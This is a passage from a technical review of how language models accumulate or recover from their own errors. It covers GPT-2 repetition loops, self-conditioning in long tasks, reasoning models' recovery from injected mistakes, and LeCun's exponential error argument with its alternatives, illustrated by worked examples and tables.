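Suppose a model scores 0.390 after real text and 0.368 right after 20 shuffled tokens, a ratio of 1.06. If its score rises to 0.382 after it writes 20 more tokens, the ratio falls to 1.02 and the model is recovering. If errors built up instead, the score might drop to 0.350 and the ratio would rise to 1.11.

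They ran the test on shuffled prefixes and on prefixes with 30 percent of the tokens replaced by random words, using both corpus BLEU and the word-level distance from the oracle. In every case the ratio fell as the gap grew. They hypothesized that a model's own prefixes do distort its writing, but that self-recovery keeps the distortion from accumulating. This would also explain why model prefixes seemed to stay within the model's "comfort zone".

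The experiments are good evidence that the effects of crude damage fade, but some of that fading needs no special ability. With 20 shuffled tokens and a gap of 60, the model wrote three-quarters of the context after the damage. If a model relies mainly on the last few dozen words, the damage would affect its output less simply because it kept writing.

Nor can either score detect every lasting error. A model that abandoned its subject after the damage could still get full marks for recovery.

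Random words are also an unusual kind of mistake. They give the model nothing to build on, so it can do little except start afresh. A fluent false statement, such as one that places the Slayer song on an invented album, makes the model more likely to write further sentences about that album. The gap experiments did not test this kind of error.

### GPT-2's repetition loops

Chiang and Chen studied a case in which a model clearly fails to recover. They had GPT-2 continue web pages from their first 50 tokens. About 93 percent of the passages ended in a loop of the same words with greedy decoding, compared with fewer than 1 percent with each of the sampling methods they tried.

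They reasoned that if exposure bias causes the loops, GPT-2 must make mistakes before a loop starts, and those mistakes must put it in an internal state that real text doesn't produce.

For the first condition, they read 50 pairs of passages without knowing which was real. Each pair contained GPT-2's text up to the start of the loop and the corresponding real text. They identified the generated passage 78 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. This rose to as much as 92 percent when the passages included the first appearance of the words that would repeat. The generated text was often less informative or less relevant to the prompt.

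They also used RoBERTa, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, because a model that writes from left to right, like GPT-2, might be biased toward GPT-2's text. They hid 15 percent of the words at random and measured the probability RoBERTa gave them. The probability dropped where the real prompt ended and GPT-2's text began. With greedy decoding it later rose again, probably because a hidden word is easy to guess when the same sentence appears elsewhere in the passage.

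For the second condition, Chiang and Chen looked at GPT-2's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. For each state from generated text, they counted how many states from real text, at the same layer and nearly the same position, lay within a fixed distance. A low count meant the state was unfamiliar. The count fell rapidly with greedy decoding, but with sampling it stayed only slightly below the count for real text. In passages that looped, it fell below the count for real text about ten tokens before the repetition began.

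The neighbor counts are weaker evidence than the reading test. They gave stable results only in the middle layers and at the largest distance tried. When the comparison text came from GPT-2's training data, the count also rose sharply before falling. Chiang and Chen suggested that GPT-2 might have been treating its strange text as text it had seen in training.

### Why loops are hard to leave

Chiang and Chen then tested what keeps a loop going. They took five sentences from a random article, added another passage one, two or three times, and used ROUGE-L to measure how closely GPT-2's continuation matched that passage. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, so a higher score means more copying.

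| Times the passage appears | Passage from a GPT-2 loop | First sentence of a real article | Last sentence of a real article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.148 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.681 | 0.331 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.492 | 0.578 |

Passages from loops were the easiest to trigger again, but repeating an ordinary sentence also made GPT-2 more likely to copy it, so each repetition makes the next one more likely. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar effect in small models that work as agents, carrying out tasks by issuing commands to software. These models often repeat a command that has just failed, because the failed command is now part of their context.

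This is strong evidence that a mistake can amplify itself under greedy decoding, but weaker evidence that earlier mistakes start the loops. Chiang and Chen compared looping passages with real text, but the 7 percent of greedy passages that never looped would be a better comparison. If those contained just as many early mistakes, something else must trigger the loops. Some loops may start without any mistake, because always choosing the most probable word can cause repetition even in a perfect model.

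The two teams largely agree about sampling. Chiang and Chen found few loops and nearly normal hidden states when GPT-2 generated text by sampling, and concluded that exposure bias is less likely to be the cause of any bad text it produces this way. But a passage with no loops and nearly normal hidden states can still describe a battle that never happened, so their tests don't show whether sampled text degrades in other ways.

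### Reasoning models can loop too

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, every model looped on some problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4 percent.

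In one case, they took the smaller model's text from just before a loop and had the teacher continue it, also with greedy decoding. The teacher made progress without getting stuck, so the prefix alone did not cause the loop. The loop also depended on how well the model had learned what to do next.

Pipis and colleagues explained how imperfect learning can start a loop. Suppose that at a hard point the teacher takes the right next step 70 percent of the time and restates a known fact 30 percent of the time. The student cannot distinguish the right step from four others, so maximum likelihood divides the 70 percent equally among the five, giving each 14 percent, while restating the fact keeps its 30 percent. Greedy decoding then restates the fact, and does so again when the same situation returns.

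The student's first bad choice in this example comes after good text, so exposure bias isn't needed to start the loop. It may help sustain the loop, because the model assigns the repetition a higher probability as it continues. Sampling lets the student leave the loop, but it still takes the right step only 14 percent of the time instead of 70. This fits another of their results, that at higher temperatures the loops largely disappeared but the students' responses were still much longer than the teacher's.

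### Errors that lead to new errors

Repetition is easy to see, but a model can also become less accurate without repeating itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by having a model keep a running sum. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's value to the total. The prompt supplied the values and the steps, so the model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

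They judged each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the total is 40, the next word is worth 12, and the model answers 55 instead of 52. If the following word is worth −5, then 50 counts as correct, because 55 − 5 = 50. A single mistake therefore counts as only one wrong turn, no matter how long the total stays wrong.

Even so, accuracy per turn fell as the conversation grew longer. The likely causes were the growing length of the context and the mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss that occurs with no wrong answers in the history must come from length or some other effect of the later position. Making more of the answers wrong doesn't change the length, so any further loss must come from the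 errors.

Sinha and colleagues found both effects. Length affected larger models much less, and models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect they called self-conditioning, and larger models were no less susceptible to it.

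Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggested that this was partly because the models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task rather than the most likely continuation of a text. Another reason they suggested was that the models worked out each turn largely without referring to their earlier answers.

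Other attempts to prevent self-conditioning had mixed results:

- Asking ordinary models to work step by step did not remove it.
- Telling models to check their previous totals helped some of them at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner.
- Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably, though this works only for tasks that don't depend on older information.

### Is self-conditioning the same as exposure bias?

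Sinha and colleagues described exposure bias as a problem similar to self-conditioning, but at the level of single tokens. In both cases, a model does worse because of what it has already written. But a model could show self-conditioning even if it had learned the true distribution of text perfectly.

Suppose half of all worksheets come from careful students, who get 99 percent of answers right, and half from careless ones, who get 50 percent right. After two correct answers, the student is probably careful, and the next answer has about an 89 percent chance of being right. After two wrong answers, the student is almost certainly careless, and the chance drops to about 50 percent. A perfect model of these worksheets would reproduce these probabilities, so it would be less accurate after errors even though it still matched the true distribution.

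EB-C would show no harm in this case, but someone who wanted the right answers would still be worse off. If real self-conditioning works partly like this, it comes from the goal of imitating text, and better imitation won't remove it. That could be why larger models showed no improvement, although Sinha and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish this explanation from a mismatch between training and generation.

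### One wrong number, carried forward

A mistake can also persist without causing any new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to copy a code, add two numbers and increase a counter by one. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own answers, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model carried the extra 10 forward and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right number, typically after one step.

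Under Sinha and colleagues' measure, a model makes no new mistake when it adds one to a count that is already wrong, because the update itself is correct. The rules also required the model to carry the count forward. But the count stays wrong for the rest of the run, and someone using the ledger would see an error on every remaining line.

In another test, Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. The counter failed in all 20 runs and was wrong on 5,072 of 8,000 lines. The model still got the code and the sum right on more than 99 percent of the steps where they applied, about as often as without the extra text. A single reminder of the true count was less reliable than constant reminders. Of 15 runs that went wrong and then received one reminder, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

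Self-conditioning may not explain every decline in a long task. The model also had to recognize records it had already seen, and it did this less well after step 200, even when Serval counted only steps with no previous mistake of any kind. That comparison included only five late errors on each of two machines, and the late records were harder because some of them repeated records from much further back.

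Similar failures occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues estimated that 20 to 48 percent of agents' failed attempts on three benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, although they had to judge this from written descriptions of the failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for agents, reports that every model running a simulated vending-machine business had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. The meltdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context was.

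### Can reasoning models correct themselves?

The Qwen3 results suggest that reasoning can protect a model from earlier errors. Experiments in 2026 tested this more directly by inserting mistakes into the reasoning.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open models by inserting wrong steps, false mathematical facts, random characters or unrelated text at five different points in their reasoning, then letting them continue. The models usually still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more reliably, and two of the strongest stayed above 99 percent accuracy even after five wrong steps.

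The models often responded with phrases like "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Expressions of doubt rose immediately after the damage and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers instead rewrote a model's correct reasoning in a more assertive style, it expressed about half as much doubt as usual and made more mistakes. Recovery therefore seems to depend partly on the model expressing doubt about earlier steps, and a change of style can make it do so less often.

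Recovering from a wrong step also lengthened the reasoning, by 9 to 32 percent in eight of the models and nearly fivefold in the ninth. Unrelated text from Wikipedia usually lengthened it much more.

Von Recum and colleagues made recovery easier by using only problems that all the models could already solve. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that recovery depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. They changed one reasoning step of Gemma-2-9B, a model without special training in reasoning, on questions it had answered correctly. The first results column shows its normal accuracy on each test, and the others show what happened after the change.

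| Test | Normal accuracy | Right answer, error ignored | Right answer, error corrected openly | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On school mathematics, the model nearly always reached the right answer but almost never mentioned the error. It could apparently find the answer without relying on the damaged step. This counts as recovery in the final score, but it doesn't show that the model detected anything. (The division between the two middle columns depends heavily on how the judge defines a correction, but the share of wrong answers does not.)

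The rows are not fully comparable, because the mathematics test used altered numbers and the other two used false statements. But when Jia and Mu altered numbers in difficult multi-step arithmetic, the share of wrong answers was 64.5 percent, about 16 times the figure for school mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained for reasoning, followed the errors less often.

Models find it harder to recover from plausible mistakes than from isolated ones. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a complete but incorrect solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. The table gives the models' accuracy on hard problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics contest.

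| Model | 2024, no draft | 2024, one wrong draft | 2025, no draft | 2025, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The open models lost much of their accuracy, while the two strongest models, both from 2025, lost little. The two sets had only 10 and 13 problems, so the strongest models' losses could be due to chance, although GPT-5 also fell from 91.1 to 84.8 percent on another contest. Models still lost accuracy when told that the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it.

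Most of these drafts came from other models, but GPT-OSS-20B had the same trouble with its own. Its accuracy declined when it repeatedly revised its previous answer, but rose when it made independent attempts and took the most common answer.

Reasoning protected Qwen3 models in Sinha and colleagues' running sum but not in the contest problems, probably because of what the models saw in each task. The running sum showed them a list of wrong totals, which contains no argument to follow, and each new step was easy to work out. In the contest problems, they saw a wrong draft with a detailed approach to a problem they found hard, and a model can reject a draft's answer while still copying its method.

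Models have improved partly by getting better at finding errors. When von Recum and colleagues asked models to find the first mistake in multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 succeeded 44 percent of the time and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 91 percent. But finding an error isn't always enough. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models solved fewer than 40 percent of problems even after learning where their reasoning had gone wrong. These models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and none was a specialized reasoning model, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

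### How both findings can be true

A model can return to fluent text without correcting its mistake. Suppose it writes that a bridge opened in 1923, when the true year is 1932. It may then write that the bridge's tenth anniversary was in 1933. That sentence is grammatical and agrees with the earlier text, so neither a fluency score nor EB-C would detect a problem, but a fact-checker would count two errors.

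If one word in fifty depends on the opening date, a mistake in that date affects only 2 percent of the words, even if every date in the article is wrong. An average over all words will barely change. The 1 or 2 percent effect that He and colleagues measured therefore doesn't show how many facts remain correct, which their tests were not designed to measure.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents. Later steps build on an early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, so the agent's work is internally consistent but wrong. The agent tends to patch small parts of this work without checking the original assumption.

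Models seem to recover most easily when they can get the right answer from something other than their own mistaken text. The translation model still had the German sentence, Serval's model had a reminder of the true count, and a model solving an easy problem can work from the question. A model writing about an imaginary Slayer album has only its own earlier sentences to work from, unless it has learned enough about the real album to contradict them.

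## Whether errors must grow with length

Models recover from some of their mistakes and carry others forward. According to a well-known argument, any model that writes one token at a time must still go wrong if the text is long enough. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented this argument in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard University, and concluded that such models are "doomed". He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

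### The exponential argument

Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that a text of n tokens is correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate per token, e, is 1 percent, a text of 100 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and a text of 1,000 tokens only 0.004 percent. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expressed this decay as a half-life of about 0.69/e tokens, which is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1 percent and 700 at 0.1 percent. Better training lengthens the half-life, but the chance of a correct text still falls exponentially with length, and LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

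Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that nothing repairs them. LeCun has conceded part of this. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls a 2024 interview in which LeCun called independence a strong assumption.

The independence assumption matters less than the other two. By the chain rule, the probability that a text has no errors is the product of each token's chance of being correct, given that all earlier tokens were correct. If that chance is always 99 percent, the formula holds even if one error makes the next far more likely.

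The probability of an error-free text depends heavily on whether the error rate is constant. The table gives this probability under three assumptions about the chance of a first error at token t, which starts at 1 percent in all three.

| Chance of a first error at token t | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 1/(t + 99) | 50% | 9% | 1% |
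| 1/(t + 9)² | 91% | 90% | 90% |

If the error rate falls fast enough as the context grows, most texts contain no errors, however long they are. If it falls more slowly, the chance of an error-free text still declines toward zero with length, but much more gradually than LeCun's formula predicts.

### A model that can recover

To see the effect of recovery, suppose a model is either on track or derailed, and an on-track model has a 1 percent chance of derailing at each token. In one version, a derailed model never recovers. In the other, it has a 20 percent chance of recovering at each token.

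| Length | Derailed at the last token, no recovery | Derailed at the last token, 20% recovery | Expected derailed tokens, no recovery | Expected derailed tokens, 20% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 9.6% | 4.3% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 tokens | 63% | 4.8% | 37 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 tokens | Almost 100% | 4.8% | 901 | 47 |

With recovery, the share of derailed texts levels off once as many texts recover as derail at each step. If that share is s, then 0.01 × (1 − s) = 0.2 × s, so s = 0.01/0.21, or 4.8 percent. The total number of derailed tokens still grows, but only in proportion to length. Without recovery, the total grows at first with roughly the square of the length, as in the worst case that Arora and colleagues took from imitation learning.

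Recovery has to be fairly quick to help this much. If a derailed model has only a 0.1 percent chance of recovering at each token, the share levels off at 91 percent.

In both versions, 63 percent of texts derail at least once in the first 100 tokens, so LeCun's formula still gives the right chance of a flawless text. It is wrong only when used to describe how much of the text is bad or whether the model is on track at the end.

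Miranda proposes testing which model better fits real systems, particularly those with a verifier such as the proof checker Lean, which can reject a bad step and let the system try again. An imperfect verifier would slow the exponential decay without eliminating it. If it catches 95 percent of errors, an error rate of 1 percent falls to about 0.05 percent, and the half-life rises from about 70 tokens to about 1,400.

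A model can also correct itself without a verifier. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong interim answer and then revise it. The chance that its answer is wrong can therefore fall as well as rise. This is a good reply to the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it doesn't establish how often models correct themselves.

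### What teacher forcing does and doesn't guarantee

LeCun's formula takes the error rate as given. We can also ask what training does to the whole text. By the chain rule, the log ratio of a text's true probability P to the model's probability Q is a sum over its tokens:

ln [P(text) / Q(text)] = Σₜ ln [P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) / Q(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)]

Averaging both sides over real texts gives an identity for KL divergence:

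KL(P‖Q) over whole texts = Σₜ (average KL divergence of the next token, after data prefixes of length t − 1)

This sum equals the teacher-forcing loss up to a constant. Training only on prefixes from the data can therefore fit the distribution of whole texts, and a perfect fit would leave no exposure bias.

An imperfect fit carries no such guarantee, because the sum contains only data prefixes. Suppose real text never derails, and the two models in the last example are otherwise perfect. Each gives real text 99 percent of the probability it should have at every token. This adds −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, per token to each model's divergence, for a total of 1.0 over 100 tokens. The chance of recovery doesn't affect the loss, because no training text contains a derailed prefix. Yet one model writes 37 derailed tokens on average and the other writes 4.6.

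Real text contains some mistakes and corrections, so models get some practice recovering from errors. A commenter quoted in the LessWrong post thought enough practice would require a dataset of model errors and their corrections many times larger than the internet. The post's author replied that a model might need to learn only how to correct small deviations, before they grow. The training loss alone can't show who is right, because the answer depends on how the model generalizes to prefixes it has rarely or never seen.

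A low enough divergence does limit the damage. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between two distributions to √(KL/2). For the two models above, this limit is 0.71 over 100 tokens, close to the true distance of 0.63. But the divergence adds up with length. At 0.4 per token, the rough estimate given earlier for the small model in He and colleagues' word-level test, the limit reaches 1 after five tokens and is no longer useful, because the distance can never exceed 1.

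Another LessWrong commenter turned this addition into a stronger version of LeCun's argument. The commenter argued that if the model differs from the true distribution at all, typical generated texts become exponentially less probable under the true distribution than typical real texts. The post's author replied that this follows from multiplying many probabilities and doesn't imply that the generated text makes less sense.

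Differences between a model and the true source can add up over a sequence even when no error leads to another. Suppose the true source produces independent coin flips that are heads 60 percent of the time, and the model produces heads 59 percent of the time. After 1,000 flips, a typical sequence from the model is about 58 times less probable under the true source than a typical real sequence. But the model's probability of heads is off by one percentage point on the thousandth flip, just as it was on the first.

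The gap can also go in the opposite direction, so the commenter was wrong about that too. If the model writes "heads" 61 percent of the time, its typical sequence is about 58 times more probable than a real one. Small differences are easier to detect in long texts, whether or not the writing gets worse.

### When the model can represent the source

Imitation learning theory long suggested that errors could grow with the square of the length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions they need not grow at all. Their result uses the squared Hellinger distance between distributions of whole texts:

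D²(P, Q) = Σ [√P(text) − √Q(text)]²

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never produce the same text. Suppose training chooses the most likely of M candidate models, one of which is the true source, using N training texts. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

D²(P, Q) ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / N

The formula for this limit does not include the length of the texts. With a million candidates, 10,000 training texts and δ at 5 percent, the limit is 0.0034. If we give each whole text a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score can fall below the source's by at most √0.0034, or about 0.06, whether the texts are 50 tokens long or 5,000.

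Longer texts don't weaken the guarantee because they also contain more evidence. A small difference that would build up over 5,000 generated tokens also builds up over 5,000 tokens of training text and lowers the likelihood the wrong model assigns to it.

The proof is easiest to follow when each step has only one right token. The source and the model then produce the same text until they first differ, so the chance that they differ somewhere is the same whether we follow the source's text or the model's. Switching from data prefixes to model prefixes therefore adds no error. The loss is at most the chance of any difference times the largest possible score. The older analysis bounded the error at a single step and multiplied it by the length, whereas Foster and colleagues directly bounded the chance of a difference anywhere in the text.

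The guarantee has three conditions:

- One of the candidate models must match the true source.
- The range of candidates must not grow with length. This is reasonable when the same parameters serve every position, as in a transformer. With separate parameters for each position, the limit gets worse in proportion to length.
- The score for a whole text must have a fixed range.

The last condition fails if we count every bad token, because a longer text can contain more of them. Foster and colleagues proved that for a source with some randomness, such as human language, keeping the *total* shortfall constant can require four times as many training texts when the length doubles. Even then, the average shortfall per token doesn't have to increase.

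Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to imitate an expert network of the same design, so a perfect match was possible. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss. But in their language task, a transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order, and it did worse as the sequences got longer. They attributed this to the task itself, because longer sequences required a more complex expert network. They estimated complexity from the size of the network's weights. This is a rough proxy, but it rose with length for the brackets and rose much less for a driving task where the loss grew only mildly.

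### When no available model fits

Language models are probably misspecified, meaning that no candidate meets the requirement of matching the true source. The most we can then ask of training is a model nearly as good as the best candidate. The approximation factor is the ratio of the trained model's squared Hellinger distance from the source to the best candidate's, excluding error that more data would remove.

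Rohatgi and colleagues proved that for next-token prediction this factor can grow in proportion to length. If the best available model has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the source, training on 1,000-token sequences could select one with a squared distance on the order of 0.1, and more data would not help. They also showed that every method that builds the model one position at a time faces the same limit in the worst case. Their example for this broader result uses separate parameters for each position and an extremely small mismatch, so it is weak evidence of how large the problem is in practice.

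The growth is not inevitable, however. Rohatgi and colleagues analyzed an alternative, the ρ-estimator, that keeps the factor constant at any length. It compares each candidate model with every other candidate on whole texts and picks the one whose worst comparison is best. Each text can contribute only a limited amount to a comparison, so a few unusual texts can't determine the result. But searching over all pairs of models is impractical for models as large as language models.

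*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how maximum likelihood goes wrong. After a common prompt, the source writes n random digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. After a rare prompt, which starts one text in n, it writes only 1s. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. It writes a 1 with probability σ(θ/√n) after the common prompt and σ(θ) after the rare one, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

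The table compares the two extreme settings for texts of 10,000 tokens. The losses are per text, in excess of the source's own.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 1 after the common prompt (should be 50%) | 50% | 50.25% |
| Chance of a 1 after the rare prompt (should be 100%) | 50% | 73.1% |
| Average loss from common prompts | 0 | 0.125 |
| Average loss from rare prompts | 0.693 | 0.313 |
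| Total loss | 0.693 | 0.438 |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the source | 0.0002 | 0.062 |

With θ = 0, the model is exactly right for all but one text in 10,000. Maximum likelihood nevertheless gives θ = 1, because the rare texts each contain 10,000 badly predicted tokens and therefore dominate the loss. Setting θ to 1 makes the common texts worse and barely helps the rare ones, since the chance of writing 10,000 1s in a row is still practically zero.

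None of this involves exposure bias, because each digit depends only on the prompt. The model's earlier digits can't affect its later ones, so EB-C would be exactly 1. Yet at 100 tokens the chosen model's squared distance from the source is about 4 times that of the model with θ = 0, and the ratio rises to about 30 at 1,000 tokens and about 300 at 10,000. Error that grows with length therefore doesn't by itself show exposure bias. Training on the model's own prefixes wouldn't help here either, because the prefixes don't affect the later digits.

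The factor of 300 is so large because the best available model is almost perfect. With θ at 1, a common text contains about 5,025 1s on average instead of 5,000. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 50, so nobody would notice the difference in a single text.

Jiang and colleagues then asked how much of this growth an efficient method could avoid. For a simple type of model that chooses between two tokens using fixed features of the prefix, they found an efficient method whose approximation factor grows at most with the square root of the length. The method gives less weight to the few texts that would otherwise pull the parameters away from a good fit for the rest. They also proved that no efficient method can do better in general if it must return a model of this type, assuming some problems in NP have no efficient randomized solution.

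Ignoring constants, the factor at 10,000 tokens is 100 instead of 10,000. The square root is a worst case, and in the two-prompt example their method stays within a constant factor of the best model. It is still unknown whether a method could do better by returning a different type of model. Transformers learn their features instead of starting with fixed ones, so these results show a possible cause of growing error but not how fast it grows in a language model.

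### Replacing the exponential curve

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose other curves for how correctness changes with length. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, carry much risk. If k of the n tokens are key, then:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all other tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues expect e_non to approach zero as the context grows, and k to grow more slowly than the text or to stop growing. The table shows how much k matters, assuming an error rate of 1 percent on key tokens and zero on the others.

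| Number of key tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 9% of tokens | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Square root of the length | 90% | 73% | 37% |
| Never more than 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The distinction between key and other tokens is sensible, but the evidence that k, the number of key tokens, grows slowly is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues rely on a finding that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. But a fixed share means that k grows in proportion to length, so the decay is still exponential, though about 11 times slower.

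They also cite the success of majority voting, in which a model solves a problem several times and gives its most common answer. They argue that if errors were uniform, repeated attempts would produce many failures and voting would not improve the answer. But voting can work under LeCun's assumptions too. If 37 percent of attempts are right and the wrong ones are scattered over many different answers, the right answer gets the most votes. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so their curves are hypotheses, not fits to data.

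Other researchers still conclude that the chance of success falls exponentially with length. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) counts a text as wrong only when it strays too far from the reference answer, which allows for harmless variation such as a paraphrase. If each token has a probability of at least ε of taking the text that far, the chance of success over L tokens is at most exp(−εL). For 100 tokens at 1 percent each, this limit is 37 percent, the same as LeCun's figure.

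The result explicitly assumes that later tokens can never bring a text closer to the reference. A model that writes "55" and then "no, 52" violates this assumption. Majumdar allows for an outside verifier that corrects the text, and shows that it can only slow the decay. The proof therefore establishes what happens without repair, but gives no reason to think that models can't repair their own text.

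Majumdar also argues that errors spread less in code, where tokens depend mostly on their neighbors, than in poetry, where distant words depend on one another. This is plausible, but the formal result doesn't show it. The result limits how fast the extra decay can be for code and how slow it can be for poetry. But the extra decay can't be faster than exponential for any task, so the limit for code also applies to poetry.

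*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) makes the no-repair assumption less openly. It says that the model cannot "roll back" an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. A standard model can't delete a token, but it can write a correction and work from that, as reasoning models often do.

The decline could also be steeper than LeCun's formula predicts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) considers a model whose chance of failure at each step rises with the failures before it, as in the self-conditioning experiments. If q is the failure rate with a clean history and c is the effect of each earlier failure, the rate at step t is approximately:

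qₜ ≈ q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q at 0.1 percent and c at 1 percent, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.27 percent at step 100 and 14 percent at step 500. By step 700 the rate exceeds 100 percent, so the formula can hold only for a limited length. The paper offers it as a rough guide and does not estimate q or c from data. The formula also assumes that the effect of a failure never fades, but He and colleagues observed that the effect of random damage to a prefix does fade.

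A plot of success against length would not be enough to choose among these curves. It could flatten because errors become rarer later in a text or because the model recovers from them. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to measure how often, at each position, a correct text goes wrong and how often a wrong one returns to a correct path.

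## Whether the answer depends on the task

He and colleagues found an effect of only 1 or 2 percent in models that were trained on Wikipedia and then continued Wikipedia articles. In many other tasks, the model also receives an input that should determine most of what it writes, such as a German sentence to translate or a noisy recording to clean up. This input can help the model recover from its mistakes, but it also makes new failures possible, such as a fluent translation unrelated to the source.

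### Translating familiar text

In a preprint, He and colleagues also ran their next-word test on a transformer that translated TED talks from German into English, using the standard IWSLT14 dataset. In this version, crowd workers saw a German sentence and the start of an English translation, which came from either the human reference or the model. After "and i would say he", for example, they could choose "'d", "was", "got", "really" or "'s" as the next word, or reject them all.

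EB-C was 0.993 after 5 words of English, 0.999 after 10 and 0.992 after 15. A value below 1 means people agreed with the model slightly more often after its own text than after a human translation, so this test gave no sign of harm. He et al. explained that the source sentence keeps the model's output close to real text.

The source text may explain only part of the result. The translation model generated its prefixes with beam search instead of ancestral sampling, and beam search may hide exposure bias by producing cleaner prefixes, a concern He and colleagues had about top-k sampling. The result also depends on how well the workers read German, because anyone who couldn't read it would have judged only whether the next word fit the English prefix.

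### Translating unfamiliar text

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, studied translation of text on subjects not covered in training. They suspected that teacher forcing makes a translation model rely too much on the words it has already written and too little on the source. This does no harm while those words are right, but after a wrong start the model may continue the wrong sentence.

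They trained a German–English model on medical text, then tested it on medical text and on four unfamiliar kinds of text: computing, law, the Koran and subtitles. They also trained a model on legal text to translate German into Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, and tested it on blogs. They then trained each model further with minimum risk training, in which a model samples its own translations and learns to favor those with higher BLEU scores. The table gives BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100 for the stronger of their two baselines.

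| Test text | Teacher forcing only | With minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| German–English, medical (familiar) | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| German–English, four other subjects | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| German–Romansh, law (familiar) | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| German–Romansh, blogs | 18.0 | 18.7 |

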